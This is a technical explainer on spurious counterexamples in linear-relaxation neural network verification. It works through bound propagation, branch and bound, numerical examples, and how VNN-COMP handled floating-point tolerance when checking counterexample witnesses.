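# Spurious Counterexamples in Neural Network Verification with Linear Relaxation

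## What does a robustness verifier prove, and why does it use linear relaxation?

Neural network verification tries to prove that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in a region. The standard problem comes from image classification, where changes too small for a person to notice can make a network mislabel a picture. There are far too many such changes to test. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a handwritten digit from the MNIST data set, which has 784 pixels. Even if each pixel could take only two values, testing every case would mean running the network on 2^784 images. Instead of testing every image, a verifier either proves that the required property holds across the whole region or finds an input that violates it. Most current verifiers are fast because they reason about a looser, linear model of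 the network. An input that violates the property in this model but not in the network itself is called a spurious counterexample.

### The property and the margin

The networks being verified are mostly feed-forward ReLU networks. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds constants, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to each result. The last layer omits the ReLU and produces one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

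Local robustness means that the classifier gives the same label to every input within a set distance of a given input x₀. The usual distance is the maximum norm, written L∞. A ball of radius ε in this norm contains every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε, so in an image every pixel may lighten or darken by up to ε independently of the others. For the correct class c and a rival class j, the margin is

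m(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x),

the correct class's score minus the rival's. The network is robust on the ball exactly when this number stays positive for every rival and every x in the ball.

The yes-or-no question is now a minimisation problem, in which the verifier looks for the lowest margin in the ball and checks its sign. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, put the problem in this form by appending a final layer that computes the margin. They also point out that a proven positive lower bound on the margin is enough to show robustness, so the verifier doesn't need the exact minimum.

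### Why the exact answer is expensive

For ReLU networks the exact problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, gave the first proof. It had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired, and their version makes plain where the difficulty sits. Suppose somebody supplies, for each ReLU, the sign of its input at the violating point. Every neuron is then a linear function, and checking whether a violation with that pattern of signs exists is a linear program: a search for a solution to linear constraints, which computers can do in polynomial time. The hard part is finding the pattern, since n neurons allow up to 2^n of them. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, the problem becomes polynomial. Without such a limit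 it is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer. (Strictly, the NP-complete problem is the search for a violating input. The opposite claim, that the property holds for every input, is coNP-complete, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes.)

Verification can take less work in practice than in the worst case. Katz and colleagues ran their solver on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and proved several properties of them. The solver could ignore many of the ReLUs altogether. Still, these networks are tiny compared with most image classifiers.

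### Relaxing one neuron

Linear relaxation avoids having to choose a pattern. Suppose the verifier has established that a neuron's input z lies between l and u everywhere in the ball. If l ≥ 0, the output y always equals z; if u ≤ 0, y is always zero. In either case, the neuron is called stable. It is already linear over the ball, so it needs no relaxation and introduces no error.

An unstable neuron has l < 0 < u, and the kink in its graph falls inside the interval. The relaxation lets the output take any value between straight lines that enclose the graph. The upper line runs from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u):

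y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The lower bounds are y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. Together with the upper bound, they form a triangle. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) observe in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that no convex relaxation of a single ReLU can be tighter. An exact encoding of the neuron uses a variable that must be 0 (inactive) or 1 (active). *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) includes a direct proof that letting this variable take any value from 0 to 1 produces exactly the same triangle.

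Some methods can use only one lower line, y ≥ αz, with α between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0 or 1 gives one of the triangle's two lower edges, and any value in between gives a line through the kink that stays below the graph on both sides. Every α in that range is safe, though some give better bounds than others.

The triangle's area is half the product of |l| and u, so looser bounds on z make the relaxation looser. Verifiers compute l and u by treating each neuron as the output of a smaller network and bounding it in the same way, layer after layer. Loose bounds in the early layers therefore enlarge the triangles in the later ones.

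### Two ways to bound the relaxed network

Once every unstable neuron has its lines, the verifier needs the relaxed bound, which is the lowest margin that the relaxation allows. With linear programming (LP), a general solver takes all the constraints and returns the true minimum of the relaxed problem. Bound propagation instead works backwards from the margin. Wherever a neuron's output appears in the formula, the method substitutes that neuron's lower line if the output has a positive coefficient and its upper line if the coefficient is negative. After the substitutions reach the first layer, only the input is left, and the margin has a lower bound of the form w·x + b. On an L∞ ball, the minimum of this expression can be computed directly as w·x₀ + b − ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

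A small case shows the arithmetic. Take the first hidden layer of the worked example in Singh and colleagues: two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two neurons with inputs z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both z₁ and z₂ range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable and each has the upper line y ≤ z/2 + 1. Let the correct class have a constant score of 2.5 and the rival a score of y₁ + y₂. In the real network y₁ + y₂ never exceeds 2, so the true minimum margin is 0.5 and the classifier is robust. Bound propagation substitutes both upper lines and gets

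m ≥ 2.5 − (z₁/2 + 1) − (z₂/2 + 1) = 0.5 − x₁,

whose lowest value is −0.5. The relaxation gap, the true minimum margin minus the relaxed bound, is 1. Plain interval arithmetic, which tracks only that each output lies between 0 and 2, does worse and gives −1.5. The lines do better because they keep track of how the two neurons depend on the same inputs, and x₂ cancels.

LP would also return −0.5 here, because only the upper lines matter. The two methods differ when a neuron's output has a positive coefficient. LP keeps both lower edges of the triangle, while bound propagation can use only one lower line. *GEAR* (2026) describes the same difference when applying bound propagation to general optimisation problems. DeepPoly, the system of Singh and colleagues, picks the edge that encloses the smaller area, so α = 0 when u ≤ −l and α = 1 otherwise. It keeps only one edge because keeping both could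 make the number of constraints explode as the analysis moves through the layers.

The advantage of bound propagation is speed. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which lets the slopes of the two lines differ from neuron to neuron and handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. CROWN computed bounds for a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Reluplex could take several hours on a network of 300 neurons, though it was solving the harder, exact problem.

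Part of this looseness can be removed. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed α-CROWN, which treats every α as adjustable and improves them all by gradient steps. With the same l and u for each neuron, the best choice of α matches the LP answer. α-CROWN can even beat the LP, because it also tightens l and u in the earlier layers, which are fixed in the LP. Its computation resembles an ordinary pass through a network, so it suits graphics processors (GPUs), whereas LP solvers mostly run on ordinary processors. The paper measured a speedup of around 30 times over a basic LP-based verifier. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) still rejects exact LP solving inside a GPU search, because the solver would hold up the thousands of sub-problems that the search handles in parallel.

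### What the sign of the bound settles

A verifier is sound if whatever it proves is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case. Relaxed verifiers are sound but incomplete because the relaxation includes everything the network can do and some things it cannot. Every real input, together with the values it produces at each neuron, satisfies all the relaxed constraints, so the relaxed minimum can never lie above the true minimum. If the relaxed minimum is positive, every real margin is also positive, which proves robustness.

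A negative relaxed bound does not show whether the classifier is robust. In the small network above, the bound was −0.5 and the classifier was robust. Lowering the correct class's score from 2.5 to 1.5 reduces the bound to −1.5 and the true minimum to −0.5, so a real violation exists. The label for an inconclusive result in the competition format that most tools share is "unknown".

A better solver for the same relaxation would not remove the problem. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that triangle relaxations can give, on networks trained for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The smallest radius at which an attack found a misclassified input was consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger than the largest radius these bounds could certify. Some of that gap may exist because attacks can miss closer misclassified inputs, but the tightest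 relaxation only slightly improved on one that needs less computation. The triangle is optimal for one neuron at a time, and much of the slack comes from treating the neurons separately.

### Branch and bound

To recover completeness, verifiers split the problem into subproblems with tighter relaxations. Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and several other early verifiers were all versions of branch and bound, which optimisation researchers had used since 1960. For ReLU networks, the branch-and-bound loop has five steps.

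1. Bound: compute the relaxed bound for the current sub-problem. If it is positive, that sub-problem is finished.
2. Test: otherwise take the candidate counterexample, the input at which the relaxation reaches its lowest margin, and run the real network on it. If the real margin is zero or negative, the property is false and the search ends.
3. Choose an unstable neuron.
4. Split on the sign of its input, making one sub-problem with z ≥ 0 and another with z ≤ 0.
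5. Repeat for both, until every sub-problem has a proof or a candidate passes the test.

The split works because it makes the chosen neuron linear. On one side y = z and on the other y = 0, so neither side needs the triangle relaxation for that neuron. Verifiers usually recompute the bounds on the other neurons as well. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) states that this limits how fast the tree of sub-problems grows.

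The small network with the score of 2.5 needs two splits. Its candidate lies at x₁ = 1, where the real margin is 0.5, so the candidate is spurious. The verifier first splits on z₁. Where z₁ ≤ 0, y₁ is 0 and the margin is at least 1.5 − z₂/2, which never falls below 0.5, so that half is verified. Where z₁ ≥ 0, the bound is still −0.5, now at the corner (1, 1), where the real margin is again 0.5. Splitting this half on z₂ leaves two sub-problems with no relaxed neurons. Both have a lowest margin of exactly 0.5, so the verifier has proved robustness.

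A run can also end by finding a real violation. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) works through an example in which the original problem has a bound of −2.1 and a spurious candidate. Its two halves have bounds of −1.8 and −2, and each also has a spurious candidate. Of the four quarters, two have a bound of 0.4 and need no more work, one has a bound of −0.3 and a spurious candidate, and the last has a bound of −1.4 and a candidate that actually violates the property. How many sub-problems a verifier must visit before it finds this violation depends on the order in which it visits them.

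The loop must end because a network has finitely many neurons to split, but in the worst case it ends only after 2^n sub-problems. Xu and colleagues found that earlier work had overlooked a problem with completeness, which arises when splits contradict each other. For example, if one neuron's input is always z and another's is −z − 1, the two can never be positive together. A sub-problem that requires both to be positive contains no inputs and is trivially safe. An LP solver detects the contradiction, but bound propagation that ignores the split conditions may return a negative bound with nothing left to split, leaving the verifier unable to decide the sub-problem. Xu and colleagues therefore used bound propagation for nearly everything and called an LP solver only where it was needed to check for such contradictions.

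Current tools still use this design. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on thirteen tools and a main track of 3,373 problems, with networks ranging from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines α-CROWN's adjustable slopes with branch and bound on GPUs, builds the split conditions into the propagation itself, and switches to exact integer programming for some smaller networks. Second place went to vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant and which also combines bound propagation with splitting on a GPU. PyRAT, in third, splits on the inputs for small problems and on ReLU neurons for larger ones. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline that never splits, came ninth. It tries an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown"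 if none of them solves the problem.

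## How can a relaxed verifier report a counterexample that does not exist?

The relaxation allows combinations of neuron values that no input can produce, and its lowest margin may occur at one of them. The input that goes with this lowest margin is the candidate counterexample. It lies inside the ball, and can be checked by running the network on it. The candidate is spurious if the network's own margin there is positive, and real otherwise.

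### Where candidates come from

An LP solver returns a value for every input coordinate and for the input and output of every neuron. The verifier keeps the input coordinates as its candidate counterexample and discards the rest. The discarded neuron values satisfy the relaxed constraints, but they may differ from the values the network computes from those coordinates.

Bound propagation ends with the linear expression w·x + b, which the verifier can minimise over an L∞ ball one coordinate at a time. It sets x_k to the lower end of its interval if w_k ≥ 0 and to the upper end if w_k < 0. The resulting point is a corner of the input box, and for an MNIST image the signs of the 784 coefficients determine which corner.

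Li and colleagues build their candidates this way in DRG-BaB, a method that uses failed candidates to choose the next split. Computing the bound already produces the weights w, so building the candidate takes almost no extra computation. They also considered using adversarial attacks, which follow the network's gradients to search for misclassified inputs, but rejected them as a source of candidates because a failed attack gives the verifier no violating input to examine, even in the relaxation.

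They describe the corner as a proxy for the exact minimiser of the relaxation, and the two can differ. Consider a network with a single input x between −1 and 1 and the margin

m(x) = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.3,

which is |x − 0.5| − 0.3. The network violates the property for every x from 0.2 to 0.8. LP keeps both lower edges of each triangle, so its relaxed minimum is −0.3 at x = 0.5, and that candidate is real. Bound propagation has one lower line per neuron, with slopes α₁ and α₂, and gets (α₁ − α₂)(x − 0.5) − 0.3. Whatever the slopes, the corner rule returns x = −1 or x = 1. The real margins there are 1.2 and 0.2, so both candidates are spurious. Whether a verifier reports a real or a spurious counterexample therefore depends partly on how it extracts the candidate.

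### The test on the real network

Running the network once on a candidate counterexample tests whether it is real. In exact arithmetic the result is conclusive for that input, but on a computer, rounding error can give the margin the wrong sign when it is close to zero.

A failed test is still useful because the margin at any permitted input is an upper bound on the true minimum, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beta-CROWN*. After one relaxation and one test, the true minimum is known to lie between the relaxed bound and the real margin at the candidate. The *Beta-CROWN* algorithm tracks both bounds and stops when the lower one reaches zero, which proves the property, or when the upper one drops below zero, which disproves it. It also stops if the two bounds are close enough together or if the list of open sub-problems outgrows the memory limit.

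### Example A: a spurious counterexample in a robust region

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, give a network small enough to check by hand. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1, and the two outputs are

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2.5).

The property is that y₂ − y₁ stays positive, so y₂ − y₁ is the margin.

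The input to the second neuron ranges from 0.5 to 4.5. That neuron is stable, and y₂ = x₁ + x₂ + 2.5 exactly. The input to the first, z = x₁ − x₂, ranges from −2 to 2, so the neuron is unstable and has the upper line y₁ ≤ z/2 + 1. The margin contains y₁ with a minus sign, so the verifier substitutes the upper line:

m ≥ (x₁ + x₂ + 2.5) − (x₁ − x₂)/2 − 1 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5.

Both weights are positive, so the corner rule gives (−1, −1), where the expression equals −0.5. This relaxed bound is negative, so the verifier has a candidate counterexample.

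On the real network, the input (−1, −1) gives z = 0, y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 0.5, for a margin of 0.5, so the candidate is spurious. The relaxation got a margin of −0.5 by setting y₁ to 1 where the network computes 0. This error is the largest the upper line allows, because the gap between the line and the ReLU is widest at z = 0 and shrinks to zero at z = −2 and z = 2.

Splitting on the sign of z proves that the property holds. Where z ≥ 0, y₁ = x₁ − x₂ and the margin is 2x₂ + 2.5, which is at least 0.5 on the whole square. Where z ≤ 0, y₁ = 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂ + 2.5, which is also at least 0.5. The true minimum margin is 0.5, and the relaxation gap is 1.

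### Example B: a spurious counterexample next to a real one

The second example, constructed for comparison, uses the same square and the same unstable neuron, with the margin

m(x) = 2 + 0.6x₁ + x₂ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Substituting the same upper line gives m ≥ 1 + 0.1x₁ + 1.5x₂. The lowest value of this bound is −0.6, again at (−1, −1). The real margin there is 2 − 0.6 − 1 − 0 = 0.4, so this candidate is spurious too.

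This time the property is false, because the real margin at (1, −1) is 2 + 0.6 − 1 − 2 = −0.4. The violations fill a thin triangle along the bottom edge that covers about 2.5% of the square.

The verifier picked the wrong corner because the relaxed margin is the real margin minus the relaxation error, and that error varies from input to input. At (1, −1), the neuron's input is 2, where the upper line touches the ReLU, so the relaxed margin equals the real one, −0.4. At (−1, −1), the neuron's input is 0 and the error is 1, which lowers a safe margin of 0.4 to −0.6. Minimising the relaxed margin can therefore select the input where the relaxation is loosest instead of the one where the real margin is lowest.

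Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ removes the error. Where x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the margin is 2 − 0.4x₁ + 2x₂, and the corner rule returns (1, −1), which the test confirms is a real counterexample. The lowest margin in the other half is 0.4, so that half needs no more work.

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed bound | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Candidate | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Real margin at the candidate | 0.5 | 0.4 |
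| True minimum margin | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Relaxation gap | 1 | 0.2 |
| Real violation in the region | none | yes, for example at (1, −1) |

Before the split, a verifier has only the first three rows, and in those rows the two problems look almost identical.

### Spurious counterexamples and false alarms

A false alarm is a failed relaxed bound on a region that contains no real violation. Example A is a false alarm. Example B is not, because its region does contain a violation, so the negative bound was a correct warning even though the verifier attached it to the wrong input. Every candidate in a false alarm is spurious, but a spurious candidate can also occur in a region that contains a real violation. Showing that a candidate is spurious therefore rules out only that input, and the rest of the region may still contain a violation.

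Many papers use "spurious counterexample" and "false alarm" as if they meant the same thing. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls a counterexample spurious if the network's real output on that input does not violate the property, and then concludes that the verifier has raised a false alarm. The paper's own worked example shows that this conclusion can be wrong. The original problem has a bound of −2.7 and a spurious candidate, and its two halves have bounds of −2.52 and −2.65. The paper labels all three as false alarms. One level further down, a sub-problem with a bound of −2 yields a real counterexample. That input also lies inside the original region and one of the two halves, so at least two of the three alarms were correct. Zhang and colleagues use the same wording, and their example that ends in a real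 violation has the same problem.

The difference in wording doesn't affect the algorithms, since both papers split after a failed test, but it matters for counting. Failed tests are easy to count because the verifier runs a test at each sub-problem it cannot prove. Counting false alarms requires the final verdict on each region, which is missing if the run times out. Counting failed tests instead overstates the number of false alarms whenever some regions contain real violations, as in example B.

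Yang and colleagues use "spurious" differently, to describe a region. They consider the set of input and neuron values that satisfy all the relaxed constraints but violate the property. If this set is not empty and contains no true counterexample, they call it a spurious region. This is close to a false alarm. Their tool, DeepSRGR, works with the constraints that define the set and doesn't need an individual candidate.

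A counterexample can also be called "not genuine" for a reason unrelated to relaxation. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues examined counterexamples that the network really does classify differently from the original input, and asked whether a human expert would call them mistakes. In one case, a small change to a handwritten 0 makes the network classify it as a 6, but the changed image also looks like a 6. They call such cases false positives. To estimate how common these are, they replaced the expert with a group of other classifiers and accepted a label if roughly 30% of the group agreed on it. By this measure, 48 of 695 counterexamples for one MNIST network were false positives, as were 12 of 615 for one CIFAR-10 network. The real network violates the formal property on all of these inputs, so none of them is spurious in the sense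 used here.

### Candidates from outside the sub-problem

After a split, a sub-problem contains only the inputs that give the chosen neurons the required signs. The corner rule still minimises over the original box, so the corner it returns may give a split neuron the wrong sign. This happens because plain bound propagation cannot use the split constraints. Wang and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x and y, each between −1 and 1. The method can work out that x + y lies between −2 and 2, but it cannot use the constraint x − y ≥ 0 from an earlier split.

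A corner from outside the sub-problem can still be a real counterexample, because the property covers the whole original ball and the splits only divide the search. Suppose the margin is 0.7 − 0.1x₁ + x₂ + ReLU(x₁) on the same square as before, and the verifier uses the lower line y ≥ 0. Its first candidate is (1, −1), where the bound is −0.4 but the real margin is 0.6, so it splits on x₁. On the side where x₁ ≥ 0, the margin is 0.7 + 0.9x₁ + x₂, and the corner rule returns (−1, −1). This input is on the other side of the split because its x₁ is negative. But it lies in the original square and its real margin is −0.2, so the verifier can stop and report it.

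When such a corner fails the test, the result is even less informative than usual, because it clears an input that was never in the sub-problem. The minimum over the whole box can also be much lower than the minimum over the part that the sub-problem covers, and the verifier then keeps splitting regions that it could have closed.

β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, brings the split conditions into the bound. For each split neuron it adds a term to the expression being minimised: −βz if the split requires z ≥ 0, and +βz if it requires z ≤ 0, with β ≥ 0. At any input that obeys the split, this term is zero or negative, so the result is still a valid lower bound for the sub-problem. At an input that breaks the split the term is positive, which makes that input less attractive to the minimiser. The verifier then adjusts every β by gradient steps to raise the bound as far as it can. If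 the bounds on the individual neurons stay fixed, the best choice of α and β gives the same value as an LP with all the split conditions.

Ignoring the split conditions during propagation can make the search much larger. On the deepest of three CIFAR-10 test networks, the method of Xu and colleagues, which ignores them, needed 2,455 branches on average, compared with 205 for β-CROWN. Both used the same rule for choosing neurons, and almost no runs on that network timed out. Wang and colleagues attribute unnecessary branches to the missing conditions, but β-CROWN also improves the bounds in the earlier layers, which may explain part of the difference.

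### Sub-problems with no inputs

Xu and colleagues use a very small network to show what bound propagation does when contradictory splits leave a sub-problem empty. Two neurons receive the same input x, between −1 and 1, and the output is f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). The property to verify, f ≥ 0, holds because the output is always 0.

Splitting both neurons gives four sub-problems. If both neurons are active, f = x − x = 0, and if both are inactive, f = 0 − 0 = 0. If the first is inactive and the second active, the verifier computes f = 0 − x, whose lowest value is −1 at x = 1. If the first is active and the second inactive, it computes f = x − 0, whose lowest value is −1 at x = −1. The last two sub-problems contain no inputs, because x would have to be both negative and non-negative. Bound propagation still returns −1 for each, along with a candidate counterexample at which the real output is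 0.

These two failed bounds are false alarms because an empty region cannot contain a violation. The verifier has nothing left to split, so it cannot prove the property, even though it is true.

### After the last split

Zhang and colleagues argue in their completeness proof that in the worst case every neuron has been split, so the sub-problem is linear and any counterexample the verifier returns must be real. This is correct with an exact LP solver. The LP contains every sign condition, so if no input satisfies them all, the solver reports that the problem is infeasible and returns no candidate. Otherwise it returns an input that produces those signs, and at that input the linear formula and the network give the same margin.

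The argument fails for bound propagation with the corner rule, which Zhang and colleagues also allow as the underlying verifier. It fails on the empty sub-problems of Xu and colleagues, and also on some that contain many inputs. One example comes from the one-input network with margin |x − 0.5| − 0.3. The sub-problem where the first neuron is inactive and the second is active covers x from −1 to 0.5, and its margin is exactly 0.2 − x because nothing is relaxed. The corner rule minimises this over the whole input interval and returns x = 1, outside the sub-problem, with a bound of −0.8. The real margin at x = 1 is 0.2, so the candidate is spurious even after the last split. The sub-problem contains real violations between x = 0.2 and x = 0.5, and an LP would return x = 0.5 with a margin of −0.3. The corner rule can only return −1 or 1 in this network, so it never finds a violation, however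 many splits the verifier makes.

Using an LP only to check whether a sub-problem is empty is also not enough. Xu and colleagues state that branch and bound becomes complete if an LP detects the empty sub-problems among those with nothing left to split. Their proof assumes that bound propagation is exact on the rest. It is exact for the linear function over the whole box, but the sub-problem may be only part of the box. Changing the constant in the one-input network from −0.3 to +0.1 makes the property true everywhere, with a lowest margin of 0.1. With DeepPoly's choice of slopes, the search still arrives at the sub-problem just described, whose margin is now 0.6 − x, and the bound over the whole interval is −0.4. The sub-problem is not empty, so checking for emptiness leaves the verifier stuck again. An LP that minimises the margin under the sign conditions returns 0.1 and closes the sub-problem.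 The algorithm that Xu and colleagues actually ran does this when more than 12,000 sub-problems are open, using an LP solver to compute their bounds as well as check for contradictions. If the LP closes a sub-problem, the algorithm tries its parent next, since closing the parent removes the whole branch.

β-CROWN reaches the same result without an LP solver. With every neuron split, the only quantities left to adjust are the β values. The bound is a concave function of them, so gradient steps with a suitable step size converge to the LP's answer. For an empty sub-problem the bound grows without limit. For the contradictory pair x ≥ 0 and −x − 1 ≥ 0, giving both the same β adds −βx − β(−x − 1) = β to the expression. The verifier can make β as large as it likes, so the bound eventually passes zero and the sub-problem drops out. Before the last split, a small number of gradient steps may miss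 a contradiction. That costs time but cannot produce a false proof.

Even when the bound is exact, the candidate input may not be a real counterexample. In the one-input network with the constant −0.3, the best β values for the sub-problem raise its bound from −0.8 to the correct minimum, −0.3. These values cancel the weight on x, so the final expression is the same at every x and the corner rule cannot identify x = 0.5. It returns an end of the interval, and the test fails. Wang and colleagues note that the upper and lower bounds meet when the verifier solves the problem exactly, but here they meet only if it picks the right input from the tied ones. Once the bound has converged to the exact minimum, a negative value still proves that the sub-problem contains a violation, but the verifier must also solve for the input to exhibit it.

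Wang and colleagues report that in most real cases the verifier finishes or runs out of time before it has split every unstable neuron.

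## What counts as a valid counterexample when computer arithmetic is inexact?

Rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic can make the test on the real network unreliable. Most networks run in 32-bit floating point, which keeps about seven significant digits. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers between 8 and 16 are about a millionth apart, so if two class scores lie near 10, the computed margin between them is either zero or at least about a millionth. A true margin of a ten-millionth therefore can't be computed correctly, and the result may have the wrong sign.

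The result also depends on the order of the operations. Suppose a neuron adds 16,777,216, then 1, then −16,777,216. The exact sum is 1. A program that adds them from left to right in 32-bit floating point gets 0, because that format cannot represent 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216. A program that adds the two large terms first gets 1. Few real networks contain terms this extreme, and the results usually differ only in the last digits. But GPUs, CPUs and different software libraries may add the same terms in different orders. A verifier can therefore compute a negative margin and report a violation, while another program running the same network on the same input finds none.

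Differences this small matter only when the margin is close to zero, so they would not change the verdict on the candidates in examples A and B.

Rounding can also make it unclear whether an input lies inside the box. The corner rule always returns an input on the edge of the box, and attacks often do too. If the upper limit of a coordinate is 0.1, the nearest 32-bit floating-point number is about 0.1000000015, which is slightly too large. Whether that input counts as inside the box depends on how precisely the checking program stores the limit.

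### The 2026 rules

VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, needs a rule for such cases because it awards points for counterexamples. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a time limit and a specification that describes what a counterexample would look like. A tool answers "sat" if it has found a violation and "unsat" if it has proved that none exists. The organisers rarely know the right answer in advance, so when tools disagree they place the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation. It must submit the violating input, called a witness. Ladner and colleagues describe how the organisers checked witnesses in 2026:

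1. They discard any network outputs in the submitted file and keep only the input.
2. They compare the input with the original limits, allowing no tolerance.
3. They run the network on it in a fixed environment: ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, a program for running networks stored in the common ONNX format, with ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12 on an ordinary processor.
4. If the recomputed outputs violate the property exactly, they label the witness CORRECT.
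5. If the outputs count as a violation only with an allowance of up to 10⁻⁴, they label it CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE.

A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout, crash or "unknown" scores zero. A tool therefore gains on average from answering only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. The organisers then rescale the scores for each benchmark, a set of related instances, so that the best tool gets 100. A tool with a negative total gets 0 for that benchmark.

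A CORRECT witness shows that the property is false, so any tool that answered "unsat" loses 150 points, but a witness that passes only with the tolerance cannot be used to penalize other tools. The table assumes that nobody else submits a better witness for the same instance.

| Outcome of the check | Tool that reported a violation | Tool that reported a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Exact violation | +10 | −150 |
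| Violation only within 10⁻⁴ | +10 | +10 |
| Input outside its limits, or no violation even within 10⁻⁴ | −150 | +10 |

The report is inconsistent about the middle row. According to one sentence, only exact violations earn the regular score, but according to a later one, violations within the tolerance also earn full points.

### Why a tolerance on the constraints causes contradictions

According to Ladner and colleagues, earlier competitions allowed for rounding by loosening the constraints. This changes the problem. Suppose the true minimum margin over the ball is 0.00005. The classifier is robust, and a tool that proves its robustness is correct. But with an output tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the input with that margin counts as a violation, so the organisers would have to accept two contradictory answers. Loosening the input limits has the same effect if there is a real violation just outside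 the ball.

The 2026 rule removes the tolerance on inputs and stops a near miss from discrediting a proof, but it can still award points for both a proof and a counterexample on the same instance. On an adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 instances, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 violations, and no tool lost points. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one instance earned points for both.

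### How the 2024 and 2025 competitions handled it

*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) gives the same points and burden of proof. The organisers already recomputed the outputs, and the written rules include no tolerance. Most of that year's difficulties concerned file formats. The main results list 281 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, and 101 for CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, but according to a note, the organisers had penalised both tools for correct results in an unexpected format. NeuralSAT finished last in the main ranking with a score of 0, and an appendix gives corrected results.

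Rounding became a visible problem in 2025. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that some inputs were valid counterexamples on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore published two sets of results, one with zero tolerance and one with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, write that they had not noticed the problem in earlier years. They used the zero-tolerance results for the official places. The tolerance only swapped fifth and sixth place, but it had a large effect on the number of penalties in the main track:

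| Tool | Violations credited, either way | Proofs credited, zero tolerance | Proofs credited, 10⁻⁶ | Penalties, zero tolerance | Penalties, 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,082 | 1,493 | 1,493 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,055 | 1,382 | 1,370 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,018 | 1,074 | 1,072 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 946 | 926 | 908 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 786 | 810 | 810 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 354 | 747 | 728 | 0 | 19 |
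| SobolBox | 317 | 1,122 | 740 | 55 | 437 |

Kaulen and colleagues introduce the tolerance as a way to accept more counterexamples, but it changes no tool's count of violations and turns 433 credited proofs into wrong answers. This is probably because near-miss counterexamples already earned points under zero tolerance but could not yet be used to mark a proof wrong. If so, the official 2025 scoring worked much like the 2026 rule, with a smaller tolerance.

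For example, this affected the scores on cifar100, an image benchmark with 200 instances. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, received credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 violations, so at least 19 instances were counted as both proven and violated. With the tolerance, NNV received exactly 19 penalties across the whole main track. Without the tolerance, NNV had the top score on cifar100 and α,β-CROWN got 67.9 out of 100.

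The overlap was much larger on safeNLP, a benchmark with 1,080 instances on small text classifiers. α,β-CROWN received credit for 647 violations and SobolBox for 795 proofs, so at least 362 instances were credited as both violated and proven. SobolBox samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs, and its entry in the 2026 report describes its "unsat" answers as high-confidence but unsound. Many of these proofs were probably wrong but still received credit under zero tolerance.

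It is less clear why so many witnesses failed the exact check. Kaulen and colleagues attribute the failures to outputs that differ between machines, but that explanation would require 362 near-ties, more than half of all the violations on the benchmark. Rounding could also have caused failures by pushing inputs just outside their limits. The report does not separate the two causes.

### Who submitted invalid witnesses in 2026?

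The 2026 results list 1,135 penalties in the main track under one heading, "incorrect results and missing counterexamples". A penalty can therefore be for an invalid counterexample, a missing one, or a claimed proof refuted by another tool's counterexample.

| Tool | Penalties | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
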